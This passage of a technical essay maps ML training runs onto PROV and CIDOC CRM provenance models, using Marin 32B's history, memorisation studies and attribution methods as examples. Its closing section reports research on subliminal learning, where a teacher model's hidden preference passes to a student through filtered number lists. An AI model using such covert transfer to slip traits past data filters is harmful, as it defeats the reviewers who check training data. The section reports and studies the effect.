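| Entity | D1 Digital Object or E77 Persistent Item | One car in two places can be two PROV entities |
| Activity | D7 Digital Machine Event or E5 Event | D7 requires a person who starts it and a digital output |
| Agent | E39 Actor | PROV agents include running software |
| Usage | L10 "had input" or P16 "used specific object" | PROV can give each use its own time |
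| Generation | L11 "had output" or P94 "has created" | PROV dates the moment of completion |
| Derivation | L21 and L22, through a D3 Formal Derivation | D3 requires a deterministic algorithm |
| Plan | E29 Design or Procedure, through P33 | PROV can link the plan to the agent who relied on it |
| Specialization | No obvious equivalent | PROV links a thing to a particular version of it |

Much of this would convert with a little work, but software agents, specialization, and derivation through a nondeterministic process would be harder. A converter could replace L21 and L22 with the broader P16 and P94, but the result would no longer state that the source influenced the product. The converter could also add properties to CRMdig, but then the claim would not be true of CRMdig as published. The claim therefore looks too strong for PROV, at least until someone converts real records in both directions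 without losing information.

PROV's neutrality also makes some searches slower. In *Workflow Provenance in the Lifecycle of Scientific Machine Learning*, Souza, Azevedo and colleagues (2021) extended PROV with types for machine learning and called the result PROV-ML. A query for the training stages in a record needed one clause with PROV-ML and four without it, because it then had to look for activities tagged "Training". They also tested three queries in three databases, on synthetic records of about ten million statements. With PROV-ML, the most complex query ran 16.6 times faster in one database, three times faster in another, and at about the same speed in the third, while the simplest query ran no faster in any of them. A company with complicated questions about its training runs would probably want such an extension, but outsiders would then have to learn its terms.

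### Tools that write PROV from training jobs

The record of a long training job is too long to write by hand, so engineers usually insert hooks into the training program, which are calls that record what the program is doing. Souza and colleagues did this with a system called ProvLake. Two more recent tools also produce PROV records. *DLProv* (Pina, 2025) is a set of services that work with several machine-learning toolkits, and *yProv4ML* (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025) is a library mainly for PyTorch, a common toolkit for building neural networks.

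In the table, a GPU is the kind of chip that does most of the computation in training, and an epoch is one pass through the training data.

| | ProvLake (2021) | DLProv (2025) | yProv4ML (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks | Calls at the start and end of each batch | Calls around each step, and a report after each epoch | Logging calls between the start and end of a run |
| What they log | Settings, losses, evaluations, data sources, job details | Settings, data preparation, results, hardware, user | Settings, losses, files, checkpoints, software environment, energy use |
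| Largest test | 48 GPUs, shared by eight jobs; model size not given | 2 GPUs; ResNet50, an image model | 128 GPUs with models of up to 1.4 billion weights; up to 512 GPUs in other benchmarks |
| Extra running time | 0.67% in the best setting | 0.5–1.4% | In a chart only, for a small test |
| File size | Not given | Not given | 2.35–39.82 MB, depending on format |

Souza and colleagues reported that ProvLake's overhead was below 1%. They had access to a cluster with 393 nodes and 946 GPUs, but measured the overhead on only eight nodes with six GPUs each. These nodes ran eight separate training jobs, which works out at six GPUs per job. The jobs trained models to identify geological structures in seismic images for the oil and gas industry, and each produced about 15,000 capture events.

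Recording these events added 8.6 seconds to a running time of 21.3 minutes in the fastest of six settings, where the library sent events to the tracking service 50 at a time. Sending them one by one was about 7% slower, so the low overhead depended on grouping them. Keeping a backup copy on the local disk made almost no difference. As the number of jobs rose from one to eight, the median running time stayed between 21.4 and 21.6 minutes. This is good evidence that one tracking service can handle several jobs at once, but the experiment did not test a single model spread over many machines.

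DLProv requires the engineer to mark each step, such as splitting the data or training the model, and to state which steps depend on which. At the end of every epoch, the toolkit calls a function that reports the loss and accuracy. The information goes to a database during training, so the engineer can query it before the job ends. Afterwards, DLProv can export the chosen model's history as a PROV file to accompany the model. For a ResNet50 model trained on small photographs, the exported file listed the optimiser, learning rate, batch size, number of epochs, computer and user. Pina also describes a version built into the toolkit Keras, which needs fewer changes to the training program but is tied to one version of Keras.

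DLProv added about 1.4% to the running time of a small network that classified handwritten digits. For ResNet50, it added 1.0% over 50 epochs and 0.5% over 100. MLflow, a popular experiment tracker, added between 4.3% and 5.8% in the same tests. Each figure is an average of ten runs. Early on, some runs without tracking took longer than runs with DLProv. Pina attributed this to uneven use of the processor and corrected it by restricting the jobs to specific cores. Such small differences are hard to measure, so the finding that the overhead was low is more reliable than the exact percentages.

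In another experiment, a program for transcribing handwritten Portuguese used a pretrained model. Raising one threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 increased its accuracy on a sample from 6.25% to 8.59%. Pina could not tell whether a mismatch with the model's original training had contributed to these results, because nothing documented that training. A capture tool records only what happens after someone installs it, so a developer who starts from another company's weights will have the same gap in their records.

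Automatic checking is worthwhile because even a specialist can easily misuse PROV's relations. At one point in the article, Pina writes that a data set "wasDerivedFrom" an encoding activity. In PROV, derivation connects two entities, and nothing can be both an entity and an activity, so a record in that form would be invalid. This may just be loose wording, since the article uses the relation correctly elsewhere.

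With yProv4ML, an engineer starts a run, logs information and ends the run. The library has separate functions for logging fixed settings, values that change during training, files, checkpoints and energy use. It automatically adds environment variables and the list of required software. When a job runs as many processes, each can write its own file, and a PROV collection can link the files. This is important for large runs, in which thousands of processes may train a single model.

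The latest version of the tool treats whatever the engineer logs as an output unless the engineer marks it as an input, according to *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025). If the engineer forgot to mark the training data, the record would show that the run had generated its own data. PROV's consistency check could easily pass this record, because the order of events in it is possible.

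The same paper describes the larger test, which ran on Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. To compare energy use with the loss, the team trained models with between 100 million and 1.4 billion weights on 23 years of satellite images of the atmosphere, using 8 to 128 GPUs. Padovani and colleagues give no figure for the time that logging added to these runs. They tested overhead only on the small handwritten-digit task, where logging all the system measurements took the longest. They list reducing the overhead as future work.

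Padovani and colleagues report that a record stored entirely in JSON, a text format, took up 39.82 MB. Moving the long series of measurements into a format designed for numerical data reduced the total to 2.74 MB or 2.35 MB, depending on the format. Ordinary compression reduced the JSON file to 8.65 MB, so storing numbers as text accounts for much of the original size. Since they do not say which run produced the file, it is hard to estimate how the size would grow with the model or the machine.

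### The distance from frontier scale

Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights, on up to 16,384 GPUs, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The training used up to 32 times as many GPUs as the largest yProv4ML benchmarks, and the model has almost 290 times as many weights as the largest one in the satellite study. Llama 3.1 is an old model by the standards of late 2026.

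The tests were also short. ProvLake's jobs took about 21 minutes, and the satellite study limited each experiment to two hours. A frontier run has more hardware failures, restarts and changes of plan, the events that most need a record. None of the test reports mentions a job that crashed and resumed from a checkpoint. The tests also involved images, not language models, and none included reinforcement learning. A short search found no 2026 test that comes closer to a frontier run, although frontier developers keep extensive logs and may have tried something similar in private.

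Storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle. If each of Meta's 16,384 GPUs had its own process and each process wrote a 2.35 MB file, the files would total about 38.5 GB. A single copy of the weights, at two bytes per weight, takes up 810 GB. A run lasting months would produce larger files, but the developer would also save many checkpoints.

The number of events could be a greater problem. A ProvLake job with six GPUs sent about 12 events per second. At the same rate per GPU, a run on Meta's scale would send about 32,000 per second. But the GPUs in such a run all contribute to the same optimiser step, so the record can give the loss and learning rate once per step. It would then need a separate entry for a GPU only when something happened to it, such as a failure or a replacement.

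## A training run written out as a chain of events

Few developers publish enough about a training run to fill in an event record. Meta set a precedent in 2022 by publishing the logbook for its OPT-175B model, which contains engineers' notes on failures and restarts. Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) and Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, have published more recent accounts.

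The best run to write out this way is that of Marin 32B, a language model with 32 billion weights that the Marin team trained in 2025. *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's report on its own models, covers more stages and comes with separate data sets for most of them, but Marin's retrospective on the 32B run gives step numbers for the problems and attempted repairs, and the reasons for them. The team has since trained a much larger model, Marin 535B-A23B, which finished pre-training on 5 November 2026 (Dial, 2026, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*). But a troubled run is a better test of a record, and in the early weeks of the larger run, Hall (2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*) described it as going "almost boringly well".

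### Matching training steps to classes

The mapping below is new. Neither the Marin team nor the CIDOC CRM group has proposed or endorsed it.

| Training step | CIDOC CRM and CRMdig | PROV |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a published data set | D12 Data Transfer Event | Activity |
| Removing duplicates, filtering | D10 Software Execution, with separate D1 Digital Objects for the data before and after | Activity that uses one entity and generates another |
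| Deciding on a change | E7 Activity, with P17 "was motivated by" for the reason | Activity, with the reason in an added attribute |
| Run segment | D10 Software Execution | Activity |
| Saving a checkpoint | L11 "had output", and L18 "has modified" for the disk | Generation |
| Changing the architecture | D10 that converts the old checkpoint, then a new segment | Activity that generates a new entity, then another activity |
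| Merging checkpoints | One D10 with several inputs | Activity with several usages and derivations |
| Reinforcement learning | D10 that outputs the model's answers as well as new weights | Activity that generates both |
| Evaluation | D10 that outputs a D9 Data Object with the scores | Activity that generates the scores |
| Abandoning a branch | E7 Activity for the decision | Activity, with invalidation only if someone deletes the files |
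| Release | E7 Activity, with a D12 for the upload | Activity, often with a new specialization of the product |

CRMdig's measurement class, D11, doesn't fit an evaluation because it is for physical properties, and a test score isn't one. Neither model has a class for abandoning a branch, because nothing has to happen to the files. An abandoned branch has no link to the released model.

The decision has its own row because Doerr and colleagues define a machine event as one that follows a human activity. Separate rows let the record include a decision that led to no machine event. They also let it include a change that nobody decided to make, which happened in this run.

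### The events of Marin 32B

The team planned to scale up the recipe for its earlier model, which had 8 billion weights. It began training early and changed the recipe as evidence came in. For about 70,000 steps, the loss fell roughly as expected but with many spikes. Engineers tightened the limits on how far each step could move the weights, which reduced the spikes but did not remove them. By step 80,000, the spikes were unavoidable.

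Two rescue attempts started from the checkpoint at step 80,000. In the first, which the team called "necromancy", engineers rebuilt the optimiser's state. In the second, they switched to an optimiser called Muon. After both failed, they changed the architecture by adding QK-Norm, which rescales the vectors a model compares when it relates one token to another, and the spikes disappeared.

The last stage was a cooldown, in which engineers lower the learning rate and add better data. The first cooldown, Bison, had two faults. Its data included test questions from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and its shuffling method gave the model long runs of similar examples. The team returned to step 160,000 and ran a second cooldown, Mantis, which produced the released model.

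In the table, TPUs are Google's AI chips, and a slice is a connected group of them. Levanter is Marin's training program. The batch size is the number of sequences, each 4,096 tokens long.

| Event | Who and when | Machines and software | Inputs | Parameters | Output | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | NVIDIA and other publishers; undated | Not given | Web pages, code, mathematical text | Not given | Nemotron-CC, StarCoder Data, Proofpile 2 | The mix had worked for the 8B model |
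| Steps 0–18,500 | Marin; under way by late May 2025 | 4 TPU v5p-512 slices; Levanter | New weights; pre-training mix | Peak learning rate 0.0007; batch 8,192 | Weights at 18,500 | To scale up the 8B recipe |
| Steps 18,500–21,010 | Marin; undated | 3 v5p-512 slices; Levanter | Weights at 18,500; same mix | Batch 7,680 | Weights at 21,010 | Spare machines ran short, and the batch had to divide by 3 |
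| Steps 21,010–56,400 | Marin; undated | One v4-2048 slice; Levanter | Weights at 21,010; same mix | Batch 8,192 | Weights at about 56,400 | The earlier machines were no longer reliably available |
| Steps 56,400–72,233 | Marin; undated | v4-2048; Levanter | Weights at about 56,400; same mix | Gradient limit cut from 1.0 to 0.2 | Weights at 72,233 | Large gradients tended to precede spikes |
| Steps 72,233 to about 74,000 | Marin; undated | v4-2048; Levanter | Weights at 72,233; same mix | Limit on unusually large updates | Weights at about 74,000 | To act on an earlier warning sign |
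| Steps from about 74,000 to 80,000 | Marin; undated | v4-2048; Levanter | Weights at about 74,000; same mix | Limit on updates off | Checkpoint at 80,000 | None: switched off by accident |
| "Necromancy" branch | Marin; undated | v4-2048; Levanter | Checkpoint at 80,000; update history | Rebuilt optimiser state | Abandoned weights | To give the update limit valid statistics |
| Muon branch | Marin; undated | v4-2048; Levanter | Checkpoint at 80,000 | Muon; learning rate 0.002 | Abandoned weights | To try an optimiser that might be more stable |
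| Steps 80,000–160,000 | Marin; undated | v4-2048; Levanter with QK-Norm | Checkpoint at 80,000; same mix | Learning rate raised again over 1,000 steps | Checkpoint at 160,000 | To stop the spikes |
| Bison cooldown, 160,000–192,000 | Marin; undated | v4-2048; Levanter | Checkpoint at 160,000; 70% old mix, 30% selected data | Falling learning rate; linear shuffle | Bison weights | A similar cooldown had worked at 8B |
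| Evaluation of Bison | Marin; undated | LM Eval Harness | Bison weights; 19 tasks | Default prompts | Scores, including 54.7 on GSM8K | To compare it with other base models |
| Mantis cooldown, 160,000 to about 174,000 | Marin; undated | v4-2048; Levanter | Checkpoint at 160,000; new mathematics data | Same schedule; Feistel shuffle | Weights at about 174,000 | To correct Bison's two faults |
| Mantis cooldown, about 174,000 to 192,000 | Marin; undated | v4-2048; Levanter | Weights at about 174,000; added Python code | Same schedule | Mantis weights | Not given |
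| Evaluation of Mantis | Marin; undated | LM Eval Harness | Mantis weights; 19 tasks | Default prompts | Scores, including 69.1 on GSM8K | To compare it with Bison and other models |
| Release | Marin; about October 2025 | Hugging Face, a model-sharing site | Mantis weights | Apache 2.0 licence | Public model marin-32b-base | To share the model and the lessons from it |

The first row has few details because the team started from data sets that others had published. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) gives much more detail for the 535B model. That model's team collected 152 open data sets with 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens. They removed 2.13 trillion tokens of duplicates and another 13.66 billion tokens from documents that shared a 13-word sequence with a benchmark. They then used software to sort the rest into 200 groups by topic and quality,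 and used just over 1,000 small training experiments to help decide how often to draw on each group.

Those experiments affected the large model only through the proportions of its data. A full record would still include them, because they explain those proportions, but one parent event linked to a table of results would be enough.

### One segment in CRMdig and PROV-N

The segment from step 80,000 to step 160,000 introduced QK-Norm. In CRMdig and CIDOC CRM terms, it looks like this:

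```
:segmentQK    is a                            D10 Software Execution
:segmentQK    P14 carried out by              :marinTeam
:segmentQK    P4  has time-span               :spanQK
:spanQK       P82 at some time within         "May 2025 to October 2025"
:segmentQK    L12 happened on device          :tpuV4_2048
:segmentQK    L23 used software or firmware   :levanter
:segmentQK    L10 had input                   :checkpoint80000
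:segmentQK    L10 had input                   :pretrainingMix
:segmentQK    L13 used parameters             :configQK
:segmentQK    L11 had output                  :checkpoint160000
:segmentQK    L24 created logfile             :lossLogQK
:segmentQK    L18 has modified                :storage
:storage      L19 stores                      :checkpoint160000
:segmentQK    P17 was motivated by            :lossSpikes
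```

The same segment in PROV-N is:

```
activity(ex:segmentQK, -, -, [ex:host="TPU v4-2048", ex:reason="loss spikes"])
agent(ex:marinTeam, [prov:type='prov:Organization'])
entity(ex:checkpoint80000)
entity(ex:pretrainingMix)
entity(ex:levanter)
entity(ex:configQK, [prov:type='prov:Plan', ex:rewarmupSteps="1000"])
entity(ex:checkpoint160000)
entity(ex:lossLogQK)
used(ex:segmentQK, ex:checkpoint80000, -, [prov:role="initial weights"])
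used(ex:segmentQK, ex:pretrainingMix, -, [prov:role="training data"])
used(ex:segmentQK, ex:levanter, -, [prov:role="training software"])
wasGeneratedBy(ex:checkpoint160000, ex:segmentQK, -)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:lossLogQK, ex:segmentQK, -)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:checkpoint160000, ex:checkpoint80000)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:checkpoint160000, ex:pretrainingMix)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:segmentQK, ex:marinTeam, ex:configQK)
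```

The hyphens stand for unknown times. PROV uses exact start and end times, so a compiler who knows only that the segment ran at some time between May and October has to leave them out or invent an attribute. CIDOC CRM can record that range with P82. The machine and the reason also need invented attributes in PROV. But PROV has a standard way to record the role of each input, and it explicitly records that the new checkpoint derives from the old one.

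The CRMdig version depends on treating the segment as a D10, a fully determined task. *Levanter* (Hall, Zhou and Liang, 2023) gives some support for this, describing the program as bitwise deterministic, so that the same configuration always gives the same result even after an interruption. If this segment isn't deterministic, the compiler can use the broader D7 instead. But L13 and L24 belong to D10, so the parameters would become an ordinary input and the logfile an ordinary output.

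Both versions omit a small conversion step. In the usual Qwen3 design, which the team adopted, QK-Norm has its own weights, and the old checkpoint had no values for them. A person or program must have supplied starting values, so the segment began from a slightly different file than the one that ended the previous segment. A strict record would include a conversion event between the two files.

### Merging and later training

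Marin 32B is a base model, meaning the team had not trained it to follow instructions, and its run had no merging step. Other open projects provide examples of both steps.

For its 7B model, Ai2 continued training from one checkpoint three times, on the same 50 billion tokens in three different orders, and averaged the results, as Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* explains. The record would have three segments with the same starting checkpoint, followed by a software execution with three inputs and one output:

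w = (w₁ + w₂ + w₃) / 3

At the point where they split, Ai2's three branches look just like Marin's rescue attempts. But all three of Ai2's branches later feed into the merged model, while nothing later derives from Marin's. Someone compiling the record could therefore delete part of a model's ancestry by removing "side branches" before the run has finished.

Ai2 released separate Olmo 3 data for pre-training, mid-training and long-document training. For the reasoning models, *Olmo 3* then lists data for supervised fine-tuning, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. Each stage can be recorded as an event with its own input. For reinforcement learning, the record also needs to list the model's own answers as an output of one update and an input to the next, or at least link to a file that contains them.

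### What the model card leaves out

Marin's model card for the 32B model is better than most. It lists the abandoned phases by name and links to the retrospective. But it gives no step numbers, no reasons for the changes and no list of machines, and some of what it includes is easy to misread.

The clearest case is its GSM8K entry, which gives Bison 54.7 and Mantis 69.1 and attributes the improvement to the Mantis cooldown. According to the retrospective, Bison had trained on the test questions, which lowered its score. The leaked copies lacked the calculation tags in the standard version of the test. After training on them, Bison assigned very low probability to the tagged version, and it did much better on the same questions without tags. So some of the 14-point difference probably comes from the format of the test, but someone who read only the card would probably conclude that better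 mathematics data had improved the model's mathematics.

An event record would connect the leaked file to the Bison segment and show that Mantis started from an earlier checkpoint. That would rule out this leak in the released model, but not test questions elsewhere in its web data.

The leak also shows why the record has to identify the exact file. The team had already corrected the program that prepared the data, but the cluster still held a copy made before the correction. CRMdig treats a file with any changed bit as a new digital object, so the old and corrected versions would have separate entries. If the record gave only the data set's name, readers could not tell the two versions apart.

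The card's description of the architecture has a similar problem. It correctly lists QK-Norm for the released model, but about 42% of the training tokens went through a version without it. An engineer who copied the final settings would not repeat the run. The engineer would also miss the team's explanation for leaving QK-Norm out at first, which was that its 8B model and a trial 70B run had both been stable without it.

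Abandoned branches also add to the computation a project uses. The card's total of 6.437 trillion tokens excludes Bison and the rescue attempts, and the card doesn't give their sizes. Bison alone used 1.074 trillion tokens, so an estimate of the project's computation should be at least a sixth higher than one based on the card's total.

### How finely to divide the run

The record could have an event for every optimiser step, segment or stage. The counts below include the Bison branch and assume 14 statements per event, as in the CRMdig example. The segment count also includes the two rescue attempts, but the step count does not, because their length is uncertain. Dial gives 18 trillion tokens and 46.1 million tokens per step for the 535B run, which is about 390,000 steps.

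| Level | Events in Marin 32B | Statements | Events in Marin 535B pre-training | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser step | 224,000 | 3.1 million | 390,000 | 5.5 million |
| Run segment | 12 known | 168 | At least 6 | 84 |
| Stage | 3 | 42 | 1 | 14 |

Even the largest of these totals is manageable, since Souza and colleagues ran their queries on records of about ten million statements. A better reason not to record every step is that most of the statements would be identical. From step 80,000 to step 160,000, the machine, the program and the data mix stayed the same, and a logfile can hold the loss and learning rate for each step. A record of every step would also refer to 192,000 intermediate versions of the released model's weights, nearly all of which existed only briefly. Storing them at two bytes per weight would take about 12 petabytes.

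Even the data order does not need a separate entry for each step. Before Mantis, Levanter calculated the position of each example in a data set of length N with the formula

p(x) = (a·x + b) mod N

where a and N have no common factor. With N = 10, a = 3 and b = 2, the program reads examples 2, 5, 8, 1 and so on until it has read all ten. The formula, its constants and the data mix are enough to work out which examples went into which batch. They also help to explain Bison's second fault: if a is very small, the program reads neighbouring examples close together, and neighbours in an unshuffled file are often alike.

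Some individual steps do matter. The team added a rule that skipped any update much larger than the recent average, so the weights did not change on certain steps. The logfile should list those steps, but they don't each need an event.

Recording only stages would lose too much detail, because all of pre-training would be a single event. That event would cover two architectures and three sets of machines, and it would not show the roughly 6,000 steps when the limit on updates was off. Dividing the run by Marin's own experiment names would be only a little better, since one experiment covers steps 0 to 80,000 and all five changes within them.

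Segments are the best basic unit. A new one begins when someone changes the data, software, settings or machines. Until step 21,010, the run used preemptible machines, which the provider can take back at any time. Under CIDOC CRM, a process that stops and restarts is two events, so strictly the first two segments could each be dozens of events. The practical solution is to keep each segment as a parent event and record the uninterrupted stretches inside it. Doerr and colleagues allow for this by treating the outputs of machine events within a wider act of creation as outputs of the whole. A restart needs its own full description only if it changed something or lost some work.

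The museum community discussed for several years how far back the record should go. CIDOC CRM's *where to stop documenting the provenance* (2018) began with a question about how to document the sources of statements in a database. In a 2019 draft guideline, Martin Doerr distinguished what a database's maintainers know directly from what they adopt from other sources. Ideally, every adopted statement would link to its source, and that source to its own sources, until the chain reached someone's direct knowledge, but Doerr called this impossible in practice. He advised linking to the next source, and copying part of its history only if there is no reliable digital resource to link to or if a local copy would be useful.

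The record for Marin 32B would link to NVIDIA's account of Nemotron-CC instead of retelling how NVIDIA filtered the web. Doerr also recommended naming the maintainer once for the whole database, as a book does with its author. A reviewer in 2020 found the draft more theoretical than practical and asked for examples. Linking to existing accounts is still a sensible rule for where a training record can stop, but it doesn't help decide how finely to divide the rest.

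### Facts missing from the published accounts

Many events in the table are undated because the retrospective gives step counts rather than calendar dates. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) dates the project's start to June. But Marin's report on the loss spikes, created on 25 June, mentions a plot of the run that a colleague had posted about a month earlier, so training must have begun by late May. The release date is also an estimate, because the Google post places it about a month before the release of Olmo 3, whose 32B base model has the label "1125", presumably for November 2025.

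The accounts of the repair also differ. In the spike report, the loss recovers from the switch to QK-Norm after about 6.5 billion tokens, while in the retrospective it takes about 10 billion. Perhaps they define recovery differently. For the rescue attempts, the retrospective's summary gives about 2,000 steps and 0.02 trillion tokens, but 2,000 steps at the full batch size would be 0.067 trillion tokens. An event record can keep the conflicting figures, with their sources, until someone checks the raw logs.

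Several other facts are missing from the retrospective:

- the number of interruptions on the preemptible machines
- the step at which the rule for skipping updates took effect
- the starting values for the QK-Norm weights
- whether the released file contains the final weights or the running average that the team used for evaluation.

The name of the person who ran the job is also missing. The Google post credits one researcher with keeping the run going all summer but doesn't name them.

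Marin's software probably logged some of this. Marin's *Executor framework* describes an experiment as a graph of steps, and a converter could turn each step into a software execution with little manual work. Each output's path contains a hash, a short code computed from the step's dependencies and only those settings that engineers have marked for versioning. Correcting the processing code may not change the hash, so an outdated copy could survive, though the team does not say whether this caused the GSM8K leak. The scheme in Marin's *lazy artifacts* uses a calendar version in the path and no content hash, which would help with the missing dates but would not reveal a changed file.

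Software is much less likely to capture reasons. A log of settings could show that the limit on updates was turned off near step 74,000, but only the team could add that this was unintended. The same log could show that Python code was added near step 174,000, but the retrospective doesn't explain why. Bison scored 29.3 on HumanEval, a programming test, and Mantis scored 42.7, so the team may well have wanted to improve the model's coding. A compiler who includes that motive should enter it as an E13 Attribute Assignment under their own name, so that nobody mistakes it for Marin's explanation.

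## What can be inferred from a chain of derivation

Compiling event records takes museums extra work, which is worthwhile when software can use the records to draw conclusions that nobody entered by hand. For example, a search can use one statement about an ivory panel to find every 3D model showing Christ. A training record can support some conclusions of this kind, but it cannot support the main inference museums make, from the content of a source to the content of something made from it.

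### Why the inference works for scans

Doerr and colleagues define a D3 Formal Derivation partly by the condition that its result "shares representative properties with the original object". For scans, that property is the match between positions in the file and positions on the object, and a later processing step counts as D3 if it preserves or improves that match. If someone halves the size of a scan, each pixel in the new file still corresponds to a particular patch of ivory, so the new file still shows the panel.

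With S(x) for "x shows the panel", the rule is

S(x) and D3(x → y) ⇒ S(y)

Software can apply the rule repeatedly, so the property passes down a chain of any length if every step is a D3. As with the ivory panel, the compiler must first have judged that each step preserves what the file shows.

A run segment takes in documents and produces weights. D3 requires a deterministic algorithm and an output that shares properties with its input. Even a perfectly repeatable run would have trouble meeting the second requirement. Marin 32B trained on about 200 tokens per weight, which is more text than the weights can store, so some documents must leave much less in the weights than others. D10 Software Execution is therefore a better class for a run segment than D3, because it is broader and doesn't require the output to preserve anything from the input.

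### What a model keeps of its training text

The simplest test of memorisation is to give a model the start of a training document and see whether the model continues it word for word. But a capable model can also guess a predictable sentence it has never seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares training passages with similar passages that the model could not have memorised.

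The experiment used OLMo 2 32B, an Ai2 model with public training data. The 5,000 training passages came from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data end. Another 5,000 passages, outside the training data, came from entries dated 2024. The model received 50 tokens of each passage and generated its most likely continuation.

| Length of continuation | Training passages repeated exactly | Rate to expect for unseen passages |
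|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

About a quarter of the apparent memorisation at 10 tokens could therefore be guesswork. At 50 tokens almost none of it could be, but the model repeated only 37 of the 5,000 passages (0.74%), all of which were in its training data. A more sensitive test, based on the probability the model assigns to the true continuation, raised the figure to 2.64% after an allowance for false positives. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports earlier estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. Even at 10%, a cataloguer who inferred that a sequence was memorised because it was in the training data would be wrong nine times out of ten.

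These figures are lower bounds because a passage that fails the test may still be in the weights in a form the prompt doesn't bring out. A model can also learn a fact without learning the sentence that stated it.

The same paper has an even clearer example of how little a derivation link reveals. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on four books from Books3, a data set Meta used in training. They compared each book with one by the same author published after the model's training cutoff. A passage counted as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any passage in the later book, excluding quotations from older texts. By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, and effectively none of *Killer Instinct*. A provenance record would have the same link from Books3 to the model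 for all four.

"Memorised" here also includes passages with probabilities so low that nobody could ever get the model to produce them. Within 100,000 attempts per passage, a user could expect to extract about 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word.

Observing a finished model cannot show why it retained one text and not another. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) investigated this by training their own models. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data, choosing at random whether each text appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The models had 1 or 8 billion weights and trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens.

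If a record includes the number of copies of a text and their position in the run, a reader could roughly estimate the chance that the model memorised it. In the *Hubble* experiments, a given number of copies of a text left a weaker trace in the larger training set, and the larger model needed fewer copies to memorise a text. In a set of smaller runs, the final model had not memorised texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training, while texts inserted only in the last quarter left a stronger trace than texts spread over the whole run. The estimate would be very rough for a frontier model, because Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the largest *Hubble* run.

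A model can also memorise some facts from a document and not others. Wei and colleagues found that models memorised occupations, email addresses and identification numbers from the same biographies to different degrees, so a single "inherited" label for the whole document would be inaccurate.

### From an output back to its sources

Training-data attribution starts from the other end. It takes something that a model wrote and estimates which training examples were responsible. The ideal method would remove one example, train the model again and measure the difference, but this would require a new training run for every example. Influence functions replace those runs with an approximation:

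influence of z on q ≈ g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here z is a training example, q is the output in question, and g is the gradient of the loss on each. The Hessian H describes how the loss curves around the final weights. Roughly, an example scores highly if an update that improves the model on it would also make the output more likely.

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers of large models usually stop before then. H is also too big to invert, so researchers approximate it. Until recently, nobody had checked systematically whether the highest-scoring examples in pre-training data had anything to do with the output. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) did so in *Under the Influence*. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction or the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and moved every sentence with that property into a separate set.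 They trained one model with the set and one without it, and checked that only the first had learned the property. Then they tested whether three versions of the method pointed back to the set.

High-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the property itself. The proportion that did, and how the others were relevant, depended on the property, the model size and the method. A sentence can score highly because it resembles the output in some other way.

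The experiment used GPT-2-type models and at most 5.6 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of Marin 32B's total. Even then, the team scored only a sample of about 5 million sentences, because scoring everything would have taken too much computation. Evidence from larger models is weaker and no more encouraging. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 test on models with 7 and 35 billion weights, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 highest-scoring documents in only 30–55% of cases. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates only weakly matched the effects of actually removing or reweighting examples.

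Attribution scores could still be useful in a record if the compiler uses E13 Attribute Assignment to enter them as estimates, so that the record can also hold a later method's results.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the memorisation tests, content was in the data but not in the model. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the opposite case, in which a model acquired another model's preferences from data that did not mention them. They called this subliminal learning.

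*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls, for example, and then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. A student model that starts from the same base model then trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction about owls. Afterwards, the student often names the owl as its favourite animal.

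The size of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. The students named the cat 3% of the time when training could change all the weights, and 87% of the time when the researchers froze the original weights and trained a very small addition to them, called a low-rank adapter.

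Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, had concluded from similar results that the effect is fragile and comes from these adapters (usually abbreviated LoRA). The evidence for fragility is good. One student named the wolf 97.9% of the time when tested with the standing instructions used in its training, but 13.0% of the time with no instructions, close to the original model's 8.9%. But the claim about adapters looks too strong. Feng and colleagues found that ordinary training also transfers the preference, given far more data, and Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, observed transfer in a small model without an adapter.

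*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes a plausible mechanism. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it generates. A student that learns to imitate those numbers acquires a similar shift, which also favours owls. When Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher as it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared. Preferences did not transfer for animals such as raccoons and frogs, for which the shift had no effect on the model's stated preferences.

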